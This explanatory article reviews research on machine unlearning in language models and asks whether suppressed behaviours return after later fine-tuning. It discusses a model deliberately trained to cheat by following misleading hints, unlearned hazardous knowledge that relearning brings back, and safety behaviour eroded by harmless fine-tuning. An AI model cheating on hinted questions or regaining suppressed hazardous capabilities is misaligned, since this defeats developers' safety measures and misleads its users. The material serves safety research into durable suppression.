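# Return of suppressed behaviours when a model is fine-tuned after unlearning

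## What unlearning, suppression and reactivation mean

Machine unlearning is further training, or direct editing of a model's weights, meant to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour without retraining the model from scratch. Developers want to use it to delete private or copyrighted text and to remove dangerous technical knowledge from models the public can use. Researchers have found that unlearned material can come back when someone trains the model further. A related question is whether unlearning one thing can cause a different behaviour, which earlier training had suppressed, to return when the model is later trained on a third task.

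Suppose a language model cheats on multiple-choice questions by picking whichever option a hint in the prompt marks as correct, even when that option is wrong. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built such a model on purpose in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. The developer trains the model until the cheating, B, stops. Later the developer makes the model unlearn a body of facts, A, such as laboratory methods for handling dangerous viruses. A customer then fine-tunes the model on mathematics problems, C, none of which contains a hint. Finally, somebody tests the model on questions that do contain hints. If the model cheats again, and would not have done so if the developer had skipped the unlearning, then unlearning A helped to bring back B. Nobody appears to have published an experiment with this whole sequence, so the evidence has to come from experiments on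 parts of it.

### Fine-tuning, loss and gradient

A language model's weights are the adjustable values that determine the probability p(y | x) it assigns to a continuation y of a prompt x. Fine-tuning further adjusts the weights of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. The loss measures how badly the model predicts that data, and is usually −log p(y | x). It is near zero when the model gives the correct continuation a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

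The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves all the weights a small distance in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. The model uses the same weights for mathematics, virology and handling hints, so a step that improves one can disturb another.

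### The main unlearning objectives

Most unlearning methods use two datasets. The forget set holds the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set holds data on which the model's performance should not change.

Gradient ascent is the simplest method. It runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, raising the prediction loss instead of lowering it, which amounts to minimising

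L(GA) = average over the forget set of log p(y | x)

This objective rewards making the forget-set text less likely, without limit. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) traced the method's main defect to this lack of a limit. In a simple classifier, the gradient from each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the example's label. The gradient is therefore near its maximum when p is nearly zero, and the weights keep changing after the example has been forgotten. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors, gradient ascent quickly reduced the model's general usefulness to zero and turned its answers to gibberish. Developers therefore usually add a second term, the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set, with a coefficient that sets its weight.

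Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is the repair that Zhang and colleagues proposed. Let r be the probability that the current model assigns to a forget-set text, divided by the probability that the model assigned to it before unlearning began. The loss is

L(NPO) = average over the forget set of (2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is 1 and the two methods take the same step. With β = 1, once the text has become ten times less likely the multiplier is about 0.18, and at a hundred times less likely it is about 0.02. NPO still rewards a lower probability, but it loses interest, so to speak, in examples that the model has mostly stopped producing. In a logistic-regression setting, the authors proved that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion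 to the number of steps under gradient ascent, and only to its logarithm under NPO.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced, acts inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer reads. Write h(x) for the activations at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(x) for those of a frozen copy of the original. RMU minimises

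‖h(x) − c·u‖² on the forget set + α × ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² on the retain set

Here u is a fixed random direction, c is a large scaling factor, and α sets the strength of the retain term. The formula contains no answers. The objective rewards large, meaningless activations on text about the forbidden topic and unchanged activations on other text. RMU reduced the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr's accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU's inventors acknowledged that the method may hide knowledge more than it removes it, since it changes only three layers. They also found that RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because training on closely related text risked teaching the unlearned material again.

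Developers can also stop a behaviour by training the model to do something else instead. In refusal training, the model learns from examples in which a question about the forbidden topic receives "I don't know" or a polite refusal. This raises the probability of a refusal, which makes the old answer less likely. Supervised fine-tuning against cheating similarly uses honest worked solutions. Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The developer samples several responses to a prompt, scores them, and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In the group-based variant that He and colleagues used, a response's score matters only relative to the scores of the other responses to the same prompt. If every sampled response is honest, they all earn the same score and the prompt produces no update, even though the weights may still support cheating.

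### Suppressed or removed

A suppressed behaviour is one that a model no longer shows, although its weights may still support it. Reactivation is the return of such a behaviour without training on examples of it. Fine-tuning on examples of cheating would teach nearly any model to cheat, so if a model that had stopped cheating starts again after such training, that is not reactivation. How fast it relearns may still be evidence of what its weights kept.

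Researchers disagree about what should count as removal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for cases where the developer names an exact subset of the training data and the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without that subset. On this definition, a low score on forget-set questions is weak evidence of unlearning, because a model retrained without the data might still answer some of them partly right, by inference or luck. A model that refuses every question scores zero, but it resembles the retrained model less than one that gets some answers partly right. Much of what researchers call unlearning would need another name, including the removal of "hazardous knowledge" that is not tied to an exact dataset.

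*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines true unlearning of a fact as zero mutual information between the answer and the unlearned weights. For example, suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and a model had learned that date. If unlearning truly removes the date, that model's weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way from those of a model that had learned 1948. The test applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

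These standards explain why two surveys classify the same methods differently. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, go by the designers' aim. They class gradient ascent and NPO as intended for removal, because their designers meant to reverse the original training, and RMU as intended for suppression. Yoon and colleagues go by what the method guarantees, and put gradient ascent and NPO under suppression of output likelihood and RMU under obfuscation. The guarantee is what matters for reactivation, and none of these methods guarantees removal. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar criticism of policy, where people treat removing data and suppressing outputs as interchangeable. The broad sense of "unlearning" is still more useful for a study of reactivation, which has to cover methods that fall short of the strict definition.

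*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a model can stop showing a behaviour long before it loses the internal ability behind it. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the models on sequences that left out half of those expansions. The share of omitted expansions in the models' output soon fell from about half to near zero. Yet when the researchers placed omitted expansions in a model's input, its internal representation hardly changed and it still predicted what came next. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

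The time to suppression also scaled with the inverse of the learning rate, and the time to the loss of representations with its inverse square, so halving the rate would double the first and quadruple the second. The researchers attribute the slow loss to noise accumulating over many updates. They found a similar gap between suppression and loss in a model pretrained on bilingual text and then fine-tuned on one language. These experiments bear on whether B persists after suppression, but they include no separate unlearning of A and do not test whether a task C brings the old behaviour back.

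A suppressed feature can also persist to different degrees. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) describes small networks in which training had silenced a feature by shifting a bias, a constant added to an output. The feature seemed equally absent from all of their outputs, but in one family of these networks, restoring the old bias was enough to recover detection of it. In others, the feature's internal contribution had weakened, and changing the bias could not recover it.

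### Four events that look alike

Somebody who finds a reformed model cheating after all three stages of training may have found any of several things. Four possible events are easy to confuse:

- A itself returns after fine-tuning on C.
- B returns as soon as the developer unlearns A, before anyone trains on C.
- B returns after fine-tuning on C, in a model that never unlearned A.
- B returns only when the developer has unlearned A and someone has also trained on C.

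Only the last is the full claim.

The return of A after C is the best known of the four. Researchers call it benign relearning when the later data does not contain the unlearned material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, treat it as a failure of unlearning, since a model that had lost the material should not regain it from data that lacks it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied small networks whose weights can be inspected individually, and found that fine-tuning on unrelated material can move the weights back along the path that the erasure took. This shows how the unlearned material itself can return when the later data lacks it, but leaves open whether some other suppressed behaviour would return with it.

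When B returns as soon as A is unlearned, C is not the cause. Unlearning itself changes the model's weights, which can have immediate side effects. *Beyond Forgetting* (Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) produced such effects deliberately by taking a method closely related to RMU and replacing its random direction with one that represents a concept. Pushing Zephyr's activations on the forget set towards a "truthful" direction cut its accuracy on hazardous questions from 54.4% to 28.2% and raised its score on a multiple-choice truthfulness test from 39.0% to 44.9%. A variant that removed the truthful direction from those activations lowered the truthfulness score to 26.1%.

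A random direction caused only small shifts in these two tests. The truthfulness score barely changed, at 38.4%, and the share of negative sentences that the model correctly labelled as negative fell from 82.5% to 77.1%. The experiment shows that unlearning A can shift behaviour that has no obvious connection with A, but it does not show a return of B, because nobody had previously suppressed truthfulness or sentiment in these models.

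B may also return after C even if the model never unlearned A. Ordinary fine-tuning can erode suppression, so a customer's mathematics data might have brought the cheating back anyway. A study by He and colleagues tested this possibility using reasoning data unrelated to cheating, separately from retraining on the original bad examples. The full claim would require a larger rise in cheating than any they found with the unrelated data.

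The remaining possibility is a joint effect, which researchers can detect only if they also measure each training stage on its own. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) used such a design in *Behavioral Couplings* to study behavioural coupling, a link between two behaviours such that fine-tuning on one brings out the other. They first trained models on documents about a fictitious character with two habits, then fine-tuned them to show one of the habits. The other habit stayed at zero after either stage alone and appeared only after both. This result supports the design but not the full claim, because their first stage taught a link between behaviours, while the claim requires a stage that unlearns something.

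The word "only" makes the full claim stricter than necessary. Cheating might rise by five percentage points after C alone, not at all after unlearning A alone, and by twenty points after both. B would then return even without the unlearning of A, but the return would be far larger with it. Most people would count that as a joint effect, and it is probably more realistic to look for than a behaviour that stays at exactly zero until both stages are complete.

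### Why a reference model is needed

Even a clean joint effect leaves one alternative open. Perhaps the model did not recover an old behaviour at all, and the later training taught it a new one that looks the same. Mathematics data in which the answer tends to follow from cues in the wording might teach any model to lean on hints. To rule this out, researchers need a reference model, one that never learned the target and receives the same later training. For the cheating case it would be a copy that nobody taught to cheat, which then goes through the same suppression training, the same unlearning of A and the same fine-tuning on C. If both models end up cheating equally often, C probably taught the habit or failed to prevent it. The excess in the model with a history of cheating is the part that suggests a return. (Papers on NPO also speak of a "reference model", but they mean the model as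 it stood just before unlearning.)

The comparison is also needed because a model may show the behaviour before it is trained to. In the experiment by He and colleagues, one of the base models switched to the hinted wrong option on 26.1% of the questions it could otherwise answer, before anyone had trained it to cheat. If a suppressed model's rate rises from 5% to 20%, it might be recovering the behaviour it was trained to show, or it might be returning towards the rate of an ordinary model.

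If a model regains unlearned facts after a few hundred steps of training, that is weak evidence that it had kept them, because, as Deeb and Roger point out, nobody knows how many steps a model without the facts would need. They split a set of independent facts in two, unlearned both parts, retrained the model on one part and tested it on the other. They state that this design works only if the same retraining does not improve the test score of a model that never learned either part.

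For material from pretraining, such a model rarely exists, because making one would mean repeating the pretraining without the target. Researchers get around this by planting the target themselves, as with TOFU's fictitious authors or the cheating habit, and using the model from before the planting as the reference. However, Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning withstands retraining better when the model learned the facts through fine-tuning rather than pretraining, so tests with planted targets may overstate how robust unlearning is.

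The comparison has to be made after C as well as before it. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compared unlearned networks with networks retrained without the forget set. The researchers froze each network's internal features and trained a new final layer on top. This exposed differences in behaviour that had not been visible straight after unlearning, and correcting the mismatched features moved the behaviour back towards that of the retrained network. Two models can therefore pass the same test straight after unlearning but behave differently once they are trained on something else.

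## How a gradient step on one task changes another

When a developer makes a model unlearn virology and a customer then fine-tunes it on mathematics, neither trains it on cheating. If the cheating comes back, it is a side effect of changing weights that all three tasks use. For a single small training step, a short calculation gives the direction and approximate size of that side effect.

### The first-order rule

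Let L_B be the model's average loss on examples of B. For the cheating habit, each example would be a question with a misleading hint, followed by the wrong option that the hint points to. These examples are used only to measure the habit, not to train the model, and a lower L_B means the model cheats more readily. Let gB be the gradient of L_B, and let gA and gC be the gradients of the ordinary prediction losses on A and C.

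When the weights move by a small amount Δ, L_B changes by about gB·Δ. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Fine-tuning on C moves the weights by −η gC, and gradient ascent on A moves them by +η gA, so

change in L_B from a descent step on C ≈ −η (gB·gC)

change in L_B from an ascent step on A ≈ +η (gB·gA)

The gradient alignment of tasks B and C is the dot product of their loss gradients, gB·gC. If this is positive, a step that teaches C also makes B more likely. Unlearning task A takes a step in the opposite direction from learning it, so it makes B more likely when gB·gA is negative, meaning that learning A would have made B less likely.

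The same rule applies to other unlearning methods. If a method minimises an objective (including any retain term) with gradient gU, each step changes L_B by about −η (gB·gU). Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used this dot product in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* to measure how unlearning affects other data. They computed it at each of about 60 steps of gradient ascent on the TOFU benchmark's invented biographies, using the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2. The effect on the forget set fell from about zero to −350,000, with negative values meaning harm. The effect on the remaining data followed a similar path and scale, and both effects were largest in the network's early layers.

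This is evidence against a simple version of the reactivation story. If unlearning A harms most other data, then gA mostly points the same way as the gradients of that data, and unlearning A should usually make an arbitrary B less likely. But the measurement is an average over a large body of text, so a particular B could still have a gradient that opposes A's. Such a B would be unusual, and researchers can check whether its gradient opposes A's before they run a long experiment.

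Two tasks can have aligned or opposed gradients without being obviously related in meaning. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) described how training on one example changes the prediction for another as the product of the learning rate and three factors. The first is the model's error on the training example. The second converts changes in the model's raw output scores into changes in log-probability. The third is the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table of dot products between gradients that measures how similar two inputs are for the model.

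In a network that classifies handwritten digits, training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9. In language models, Ren and Sutherland found that fine-tuning on many questions and answers raised the probability of answering one question with the answer to another. The models also treated all responses written by ChatGPT as very similar, regardless of topic. A customer's mathematics data could therefore be close to the cheating examples because of its format or style, even though none of it concerns hints.

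### An example with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, θ = (θ₁, θ₂), and both start at zero. B's score is uB·θ with uB = (1, 0), so it equals the first weight. The behaviour appears when this score exceeds 1. The scores of A and C rise fastest along uA = (−0.6, 0.8) and uC = (0.5, 0.866). If each task's loss is minus its score, the gradient alignment is uB·uA = −0.6 between B and A, and uB·uC = 0.5 between B and C.

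The developer unlearns A with one step of length 1 along −uA. The customer then trains on C with one step of length 1 along uC.

| Training | Weights afterwards | B's score | Does B show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Unlearning A only | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | No |
| Fine-tuning on C only | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | No |
| Unlearning A, then fine-tuning on C | (1.1, 0.066) | 1.1 | Yes |

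The model would pass a safety test straight after unlearning, since 0.6 is below the threshold. The customer's step would also have been harmless on its own. Together, the contributions add to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which crosses the threshold and produces B. Anyone who recorded only whether B appeared would wrongly conclude that the two stages interact, because B appears only after both. Researchers can distinguish addition from interaction by recording a continuous quantity, such as the log-probability of the cheating answer, as well as the rate of cheating.

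The same step on C raises A's score from −1 to about −0.61, so some of the unlearned material returns too. The result depends on the sign of the alignment between A and B. With uA = (0.6, 0.8), unlearning A would lower B's score to −0.6, and fine-tuning on C would raise it only to −0.1. The unlearning would then have protected the model against B.

The arithmetic so far does not depend on whether B was learned before, so a reference model that also started at zero would end at 1.1. If it started at −2, the two steps would leave it at −0.9 and B would stay hidden. The history of B would then account for the difference between the two models.

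### When the gradients themselves change

Real training takes thousands of steps, and every step changes the gradients that determine the next one. The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives of a loss. It gives the change in the gradient when the weights move. After one ascent step on A, the gradient of C's loss is no longer gC but about gC + η H_C gA, and the gradient of B's loss has shifted by η H_B gA. Multiplying these out shows how far the earlier step on A alters the effect of the later step on C:

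extra change in L_B ≈ −η² (gB·H_C gA + gC·H_B gA)

This term is a real interaction, unlike the sum in the two-weight example. Unlearning A can change what the model learns from the mathematics data, through H_C, or how sensitive the cheating habit is to mathematics training, through H_B. The term is proportional to η², so it is negligible for one pair of small steps, but it can build up over long training. It can be positive or negative.

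In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) worked out a related second-order effect for safety training. They ask why fine-tuning on harmless data often damages safety, when a model's safe behaviour seems to depend on only a small set of directions in a space of billions of weights. If there are d such directions and n weights, the expected squared overlap between a random update and those directions is d/n, which is close to zero.

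Their explanation is that the fine-tuning gradient may start at a right angle to the sensitive directions and then turn towards them, because the loss surface of the fine-tuning task is curved. In their model, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to γt², where t is training time and γ measures how strongly the curvature couples the two tasks. The damage grows with the square of that movement, multiplied by the sharpness λ of the safety loss:

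loss of safety ≥ constant × λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time would therefore multiply this lower bound by sixteen. Gradient alignment would be zero at the start, so measuring it then would not reveal the problem.

The proof needs assumptions that may fail in practice. It describes early training, assumes the starting model is optimal on the safety examples, and requires γ > 0. It also covers only the loss of safe responses, not what replaces them, so a model that stops giving honest answers might produce nonsense instead of cheating. In the chain from A to C, the theory covers how C erodes suppression, with no unlearning beforehand.

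### How unlearning releases probability

When A and B are alternative responses to the same prompt, unlearning one can more directly raise the probability of the other. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1, so lowering A's probability raises the combined probability of the other responses, and B may get some of that increase.

Suppose a model gives response A with probability 0.90, a safe answer with probability 0.08 and response B with probability 0.02. If the developer could remove A and keep the ratio between the other two, the safe answer would rise to 0.08/0.10 = 0.80 and B to 0.02/0.10 = 0.20. B would be ten times as likely as before, although the safe answer would still be four times as likely as B.

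Gradient ascent does not keep those proportions. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total. If the logits could move freely, one step of gradient ascent on A would change them as follows:

logit of A falls by η (1 − p_A)

logit of any other response j rises by η p_j

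Each competing answer's logit rises in proportion to the probability that answer already has. On the first step, the safe answer's logit rises by 0.08η and B's by 0.02η. This widens the gap between them, so the next step is even more unequal. With η = 1, B's probability rises from 0.02 to a peak of about 0.048 after seven steps, well below the 0.20 it would have reached under outright removal. After ten steps, B's probability has fallen to 0.011 and the safe answer's is 0.98.

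If the starting probabilities of B and the safe answer were swapped, B would end up with 0.98. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the earlier suppression left B as the runner-up on that prompt. If a developer had trained B down to just below A without making a safe answer likelier than B, the fine-tuning would bring B back.

Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved for a simple classifier that a gradient step that lowers one label's probability always raises that of the most likely other label, and found that most of the remaining labels tend to become less likely. The effect is stronger when the label being pushed down is already unlikely. This is usually the case late in gradient ascent, which keeps lowering the probability of text the model has already stopped producing. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) lists machine unlearning among the settings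 where such negative gradients occur.

Ren and Sutherland tested the prediction on language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. NPO adapts the part of DPO that pushes the rejected response down. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely, even the preferred ones. The lost probability went to the token that was already most likely at each position. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, or passes through the data. Training on the rejected responses first partly remedied the problem by making them more likely before DPO began.

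The squeezing result describes one step, and *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) warns against assuming that it holds over a whole training run. Ordinary learning in the same run can change where the probability goes, and most practical unlearning includes such learning as a retain term. NPO also takes smaller steps as the target becomes unlikely, so less probability should accumulate on the most likely output.

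Probability release can happen only when A and B compete as responses to the same prompt. Facts about viruses and a habit of following hints mostly do not. Probability release is more plausible in a model that has learned to refuse certain requests. If a developer unlearned the refusals (A), the probability they lost would most likely go to the responses they had displaced (B).

### Recovery from unrelated training in small networks

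Harvey and Stone (1995) came closest to the full sequence in *Unicycling Helps Your French*. They trained a small network on one task (A), degraded its performance by training it on another (B), and then measured its performance on A while it learned a third task (C) unrelated to either. Their task A corresponds to B in the cheating example, and their training on B corresponds to unlearning A. Task C is the third task in both.

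The argument is geometric. It treats the weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. The network performs B perfectly at point b, and its performance is assumed to worsen with distance from b. The intervening training has moved the weights to a point on a sphere of radius r around b. Training on C then moves them in a straight line towards another point, c, at distance d from b. If that line passes through the inside of the sphere, the network gets closer to b for a while, and B improves.

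When c lies outside the sphere, the line misses the interior only if the starting point is on the cap of the sphere that faces c. The cap reaches out to an angle φ from the direction of c, where cos φ = r/d. In n dimensions its share of the surface is

R = ∫₀^φ sinⁿ⁻²(α) dα / ∫₀^π sinⁿ⁻²(α) dα

If d is 1.41 times r, then φ is 45 degrees, and the cap covers 25% of a circle and about 15% of an ordinary sphere. The share falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies nearly at right angles to any given direction. A network with enough weights should therefore almost always improve on B when it begins to learn C.

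The same geometry makes a brief improvement likely, but it may be too small to notice. In a high-dimensional space, the directions from b to the starting point and from b to c are nearly perpendicular, so the network's smallest distance from b is about rd/√(r² + d²). If c is ten times as far from b as the starting point is, this distance is 0.995r. The network therefore gets only half a per cent closer to b, and after about 2% of the path to c it is further from b than when it began.

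Harvey and Stone tested the idea on a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs. The network first trained for 1,300 epochs on the original task, which consisted of 100 pairs of binary patterns. It then trained for 400 epochs on 5 new pairs, which damaged its performance on the original 100, and finally for 50 epochs on 5 further pairs. They had 20 sets of five pairs and used every ordered combination of two different sets, giving 380 runs.

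After the first epoch on C, performance on B had improved in 241 of 380 runs (63.4%). The share fell below half after the fifth epoch. In a separate experiment, instead of doing the intervening training, the researchers added a random vector to the weights that was about as long as the change that training had caused. Performance on B then improved in 248 of 380 runs (65.3%) after one epoch, and the share stayed above half for all 50 epochs.

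Both figures are far below the near-certainty of the geometric argument. Harvey and Stone note that real training breaks several of its assumptions: the weights do not travel in straight lines, many points may solve C equally well, and training moves the weights in particular directions instead of scattering them evenly over the sphere. The last difference may explain why recovery lasted longer after random noise. Unlearning also moves the weights in particular directions, so the result with short-lived recovery is the better guide to it.

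The experiment has larger gaps as evidence for the full claim. Its intervening stage taught new associations rather than unlearning any, and that training damaged B, whereas the developer in the cheating example had suppressed B beforehand. The paper reports how many runs improved but not by how much. All 380 runs started from the same trained network, so they are not independent tests.

There was no reference model either. Geoffrey Hinton suggested to the authors that the effect might be related to shrinkage, in which pulling estimates towards a common value reduces their average squared error. If training on C merely made the network's outputs less extreme, the network's error on B could fall without it recovering any old associations.

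### Why the manner of forgetting matters

Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved a stronger result for a different procedure. A linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, learns two sets of associations. Adding random noise to the weights makes it partly forget both. The network then relearns one set, and the researchers test it on the other. Any improvement on that other set is the "free lunch".

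Let n be the number of weights, and let n₁ and n₂ be the sizes of the tested and relearned sets, with n₁ + n₂ no larger than n. Stone and Jupp proved that the tested set improves with probability above one half. If n₁ and n₂ keep a fixed proportion to n, that probability approaches 1 as the network grows, under mild conditions on the inputs. The expected improvement per tested association is

(n₂/n²) × E‖x‖² × E‖v‖²

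where x is an input and v is the noise that caused the forgetting. With inputs of unit variance and noise of length 1, this reduces to n₂/n, and the error before relearning averages 1. A network with 100 weights that relearns 50 of its 100 associations should therefore recover half of what it lost on the other 50, and simulations agreed.

Noise pushes the weights away from the solution in every direction at once. Relearning one set removes the part of that displacement that affects the set, about n₂/n of its squared length. Because the displacement harmed both sets, removing part of it helps both. This recovery lasts, unlike the brief improvement in Harvey and Stone's networks, and Stone and Jupp note that the two effects have unrelated mechanisms.

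When a customer trains on new mathematics problems, the more relevant theorem covers a network that learns entirely new associations instead of relearning old ones. In this linear model, the expected recovery of the old associations is no greater than it would be from relearning. Training on new associations still removes noise from the weights along the directions it uses, but it also changes the weights to fit associations that the original solution did not fit. Unrelated training can therefore help the old associations recover on average, but only if the damage it removes exceeds the change that the new task requires.

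The result also depends on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, kept the linear network but replaced the noise with decay, multiplying all the weights by a factor r below 1. Relearning one set made the other set worse on average. In their simulation, with two sets of 50 associations and 100 weights, the loss per association grew roughly as (1 − r)². Decay shrinks every output towards zero, and relearning one set restores only a component of the weights that fits that set. That component is as likely to push the other set's outputs in the wrong direction as in the right one, so on average it adds error.

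Each unlearning method moves the weights in directions that its own objective selects, so unlearning resembles neither noise nor uniform decay. The two theorems show that the amount of forgetting cannot be used to predict whether later training will reverse it. A prediction would require knowing which directions the weights moved in when B was suppressed, and whether the later tasks move them back along those directions. Both proofs cover linear networks and small sets of associations, and neither includes a separate unlearning stage.

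### Theories from 2026

Recent work has tried to carry this reasoning over to language models. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, define an alignment score S as the probability that a model's response meets some standard, such as refusing to cheat. They derive the change in S during supervised fine-tuning as a product of S(1 − S) and the sum of two forces. In the simplest case, where the model treats different tokens as unrelated, the forces at a given position are

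rebound = −S × Σ p₊² + (1 − S) × Σ p₋²

driving = Σ (p₊ − p₋) × q

Here p₊ is the distribution of the next token in responses that meet the standard, p₋ the distribution in those that do not, and q the distribution in the training data. The sums run over all tokens. The sum of squared probabilities is 1 if the next token is always the same, and 0.1 if the probability is spread evenly over ten tokens. The rebound is therefore much stronger in a well-aligned model with one stock refusal than in a model that refuses in many different ways. Mathematics data unrelated to the standard would supply little driving force, but the rebound would remain.

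Huang and colleagues tested this on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Models whose safety training used narrow templates lost their safety faster than those trained on diverse refusals, even when the later data was a general instruction-following set. Every model had been warmed up on that same set before its safety training, so some of the loss may reflect a return to familiar data. Huang and colleagues present the results as consistent with their theory, not as measurements of the forces. They limit the theory to supervised fine-tuning on modest amounts of data, during which the tangent kernel stays fairly stable.

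The factor S(1 − S) suggests that unlearning could make B more sensitive to C. In the three-response example, B rises from 0.02 to 0.20 when A disappears. If the other responses count as aligned, the factor rises from 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 to 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16. With the forces unchanged, the same small step on C would move B's probability about eight times as far. This is an inference from the formula, since the experiments had no unlearning stage, and the forces would probably change when A disappeared.

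A second line of work studies how unlearning damages related knowledge. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) examines knowledge-graph embeddings, which store each person, place or thing as a list of numbers and score a fact from the lists of the two things it connects. Unlearning a fact changes those lists, which also disturbs true facts about the same things. When later training repairs the true facts, it moves the lists back, and the forgotten fact returns.

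In a linear approximation, Fazel and colleagues could write down how much of the unlearning survives. Along each independent direction, the surviving fraction is

σ / (λ + σ)

where λ measures how strongly that direction affects the facts in the later training, and σ is smaller when the later training lasts longer. If λ is nine times σ, only a tenth of the change survives. Directions that do not affect the later data keep all of it.

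The reference model was retrained from scratch without the forgotten facts. After the harshest later training tested, a model unlearned with one existing method regained more than the reference model did, and the excess was about as large as the amount the method had removed. A new method that accounted for the later training cut this excess by about half.

The experiment concerns the return of A, not B, and only in knowledge graphs. If the same filter applied to language models, it would often work against the full claim. Suppose that unlearning A had slightly strengthened B, as in the two-weight example. Later training that undid the unlearning would tend to undo this increase as well. B would benefit only if the increase came from weight changes in directions that training on C does not affect, or if training on C strengthened B independently.

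Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that a model lost old knowledge and then partly recovered it during a single run of fine-tuning. They trained a transformer on facts about two groups of invented people. Each group had its own pool of possible answers, such as home towns. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came only from the second group's pool. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on the same new people, and later slowly declined.

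A shift shared by all the old facts explains this. At first, every new example pushes the model towards the second pool of answers. Because the network represents questions about different people similarly, this also moves its internal representations of the old facts in the same direction. Their positions relative to one another stay the same, but the model gives the new answers instead of the old ones. Once the network has learned the new people individually, the shift makes them harder to tell apart, because a transformer's normalisation layers rescale each internal representation to a fixed size and a large shared component leaves less room for what distinguishes one person from another. Training then removes the shift, and the old facts become retrievable again. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting decline.

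When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the transformer's outputs, the collapse disappeared. They also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts whose answers did not overlap with those of the tracked old facts. The old facts recovered when the new facts were arbitrary, such as invented people with randomly chosen employers. They did not recover when the new facts were about real products, perhaps because a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shift stayed useful. In both cases, removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

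If earlier training had suppressed B through a shared shift of this kind, later training on any task that removed the shift could bring B back, even with no examples of B in the data. Suppression that changed B's own representations would be harder to reverse. However, the study didn't include deliberate suppression or unlearning, and the same fine-tuning data both hid the old facts and restored them. The study also used only one pretrained model, and it predicts that recovery through normalisation will be weaker on real data.

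## Return of unlearned material after fine-tuning on other data

Benign relearning, the return of A after fine-tuning on C, is the best-documented part of the chain. In the running example, the model would regain its knowledge of virology after the customer trained it on mathematics. None of the experiments includes a second, previously suppressed behaviour, so they provide evidence about B only by analogy. Developers suppress cheating with methods much like those they use for unlearning, so the same weakness may affect both.

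### The first experiments on language models

By 2024 researchers knew that a little fine-tuning on the forget set restores what a model has unlearned. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned unlearned models on data that did not contain the answers.

In one experiment, researchers used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, unlearn 200 questions and answers about ten of TOFU's invented authors. They picked one book by each author, fine-tuned the model on a sample of the questions and answers that didn't name it, and checked whether the model could produce the missing title. In another experiment, they trained Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter novels and fan discussions, then made it unlearn them by training it on altered versions of the text. They then fine-tuned it on data that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger",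 and the model had to name the character.

In both experiments, the model produced the missing words more than 70% of the time if the unlearning had been brief. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 steps of fine-tuning, however long the unlearning had lasted. Harvey and Stone saw a similarly short-lived recovery in their small networks. A developer who tests a model only at the end of fine-tuning could therefore miss a temporary return of the unlearned material.

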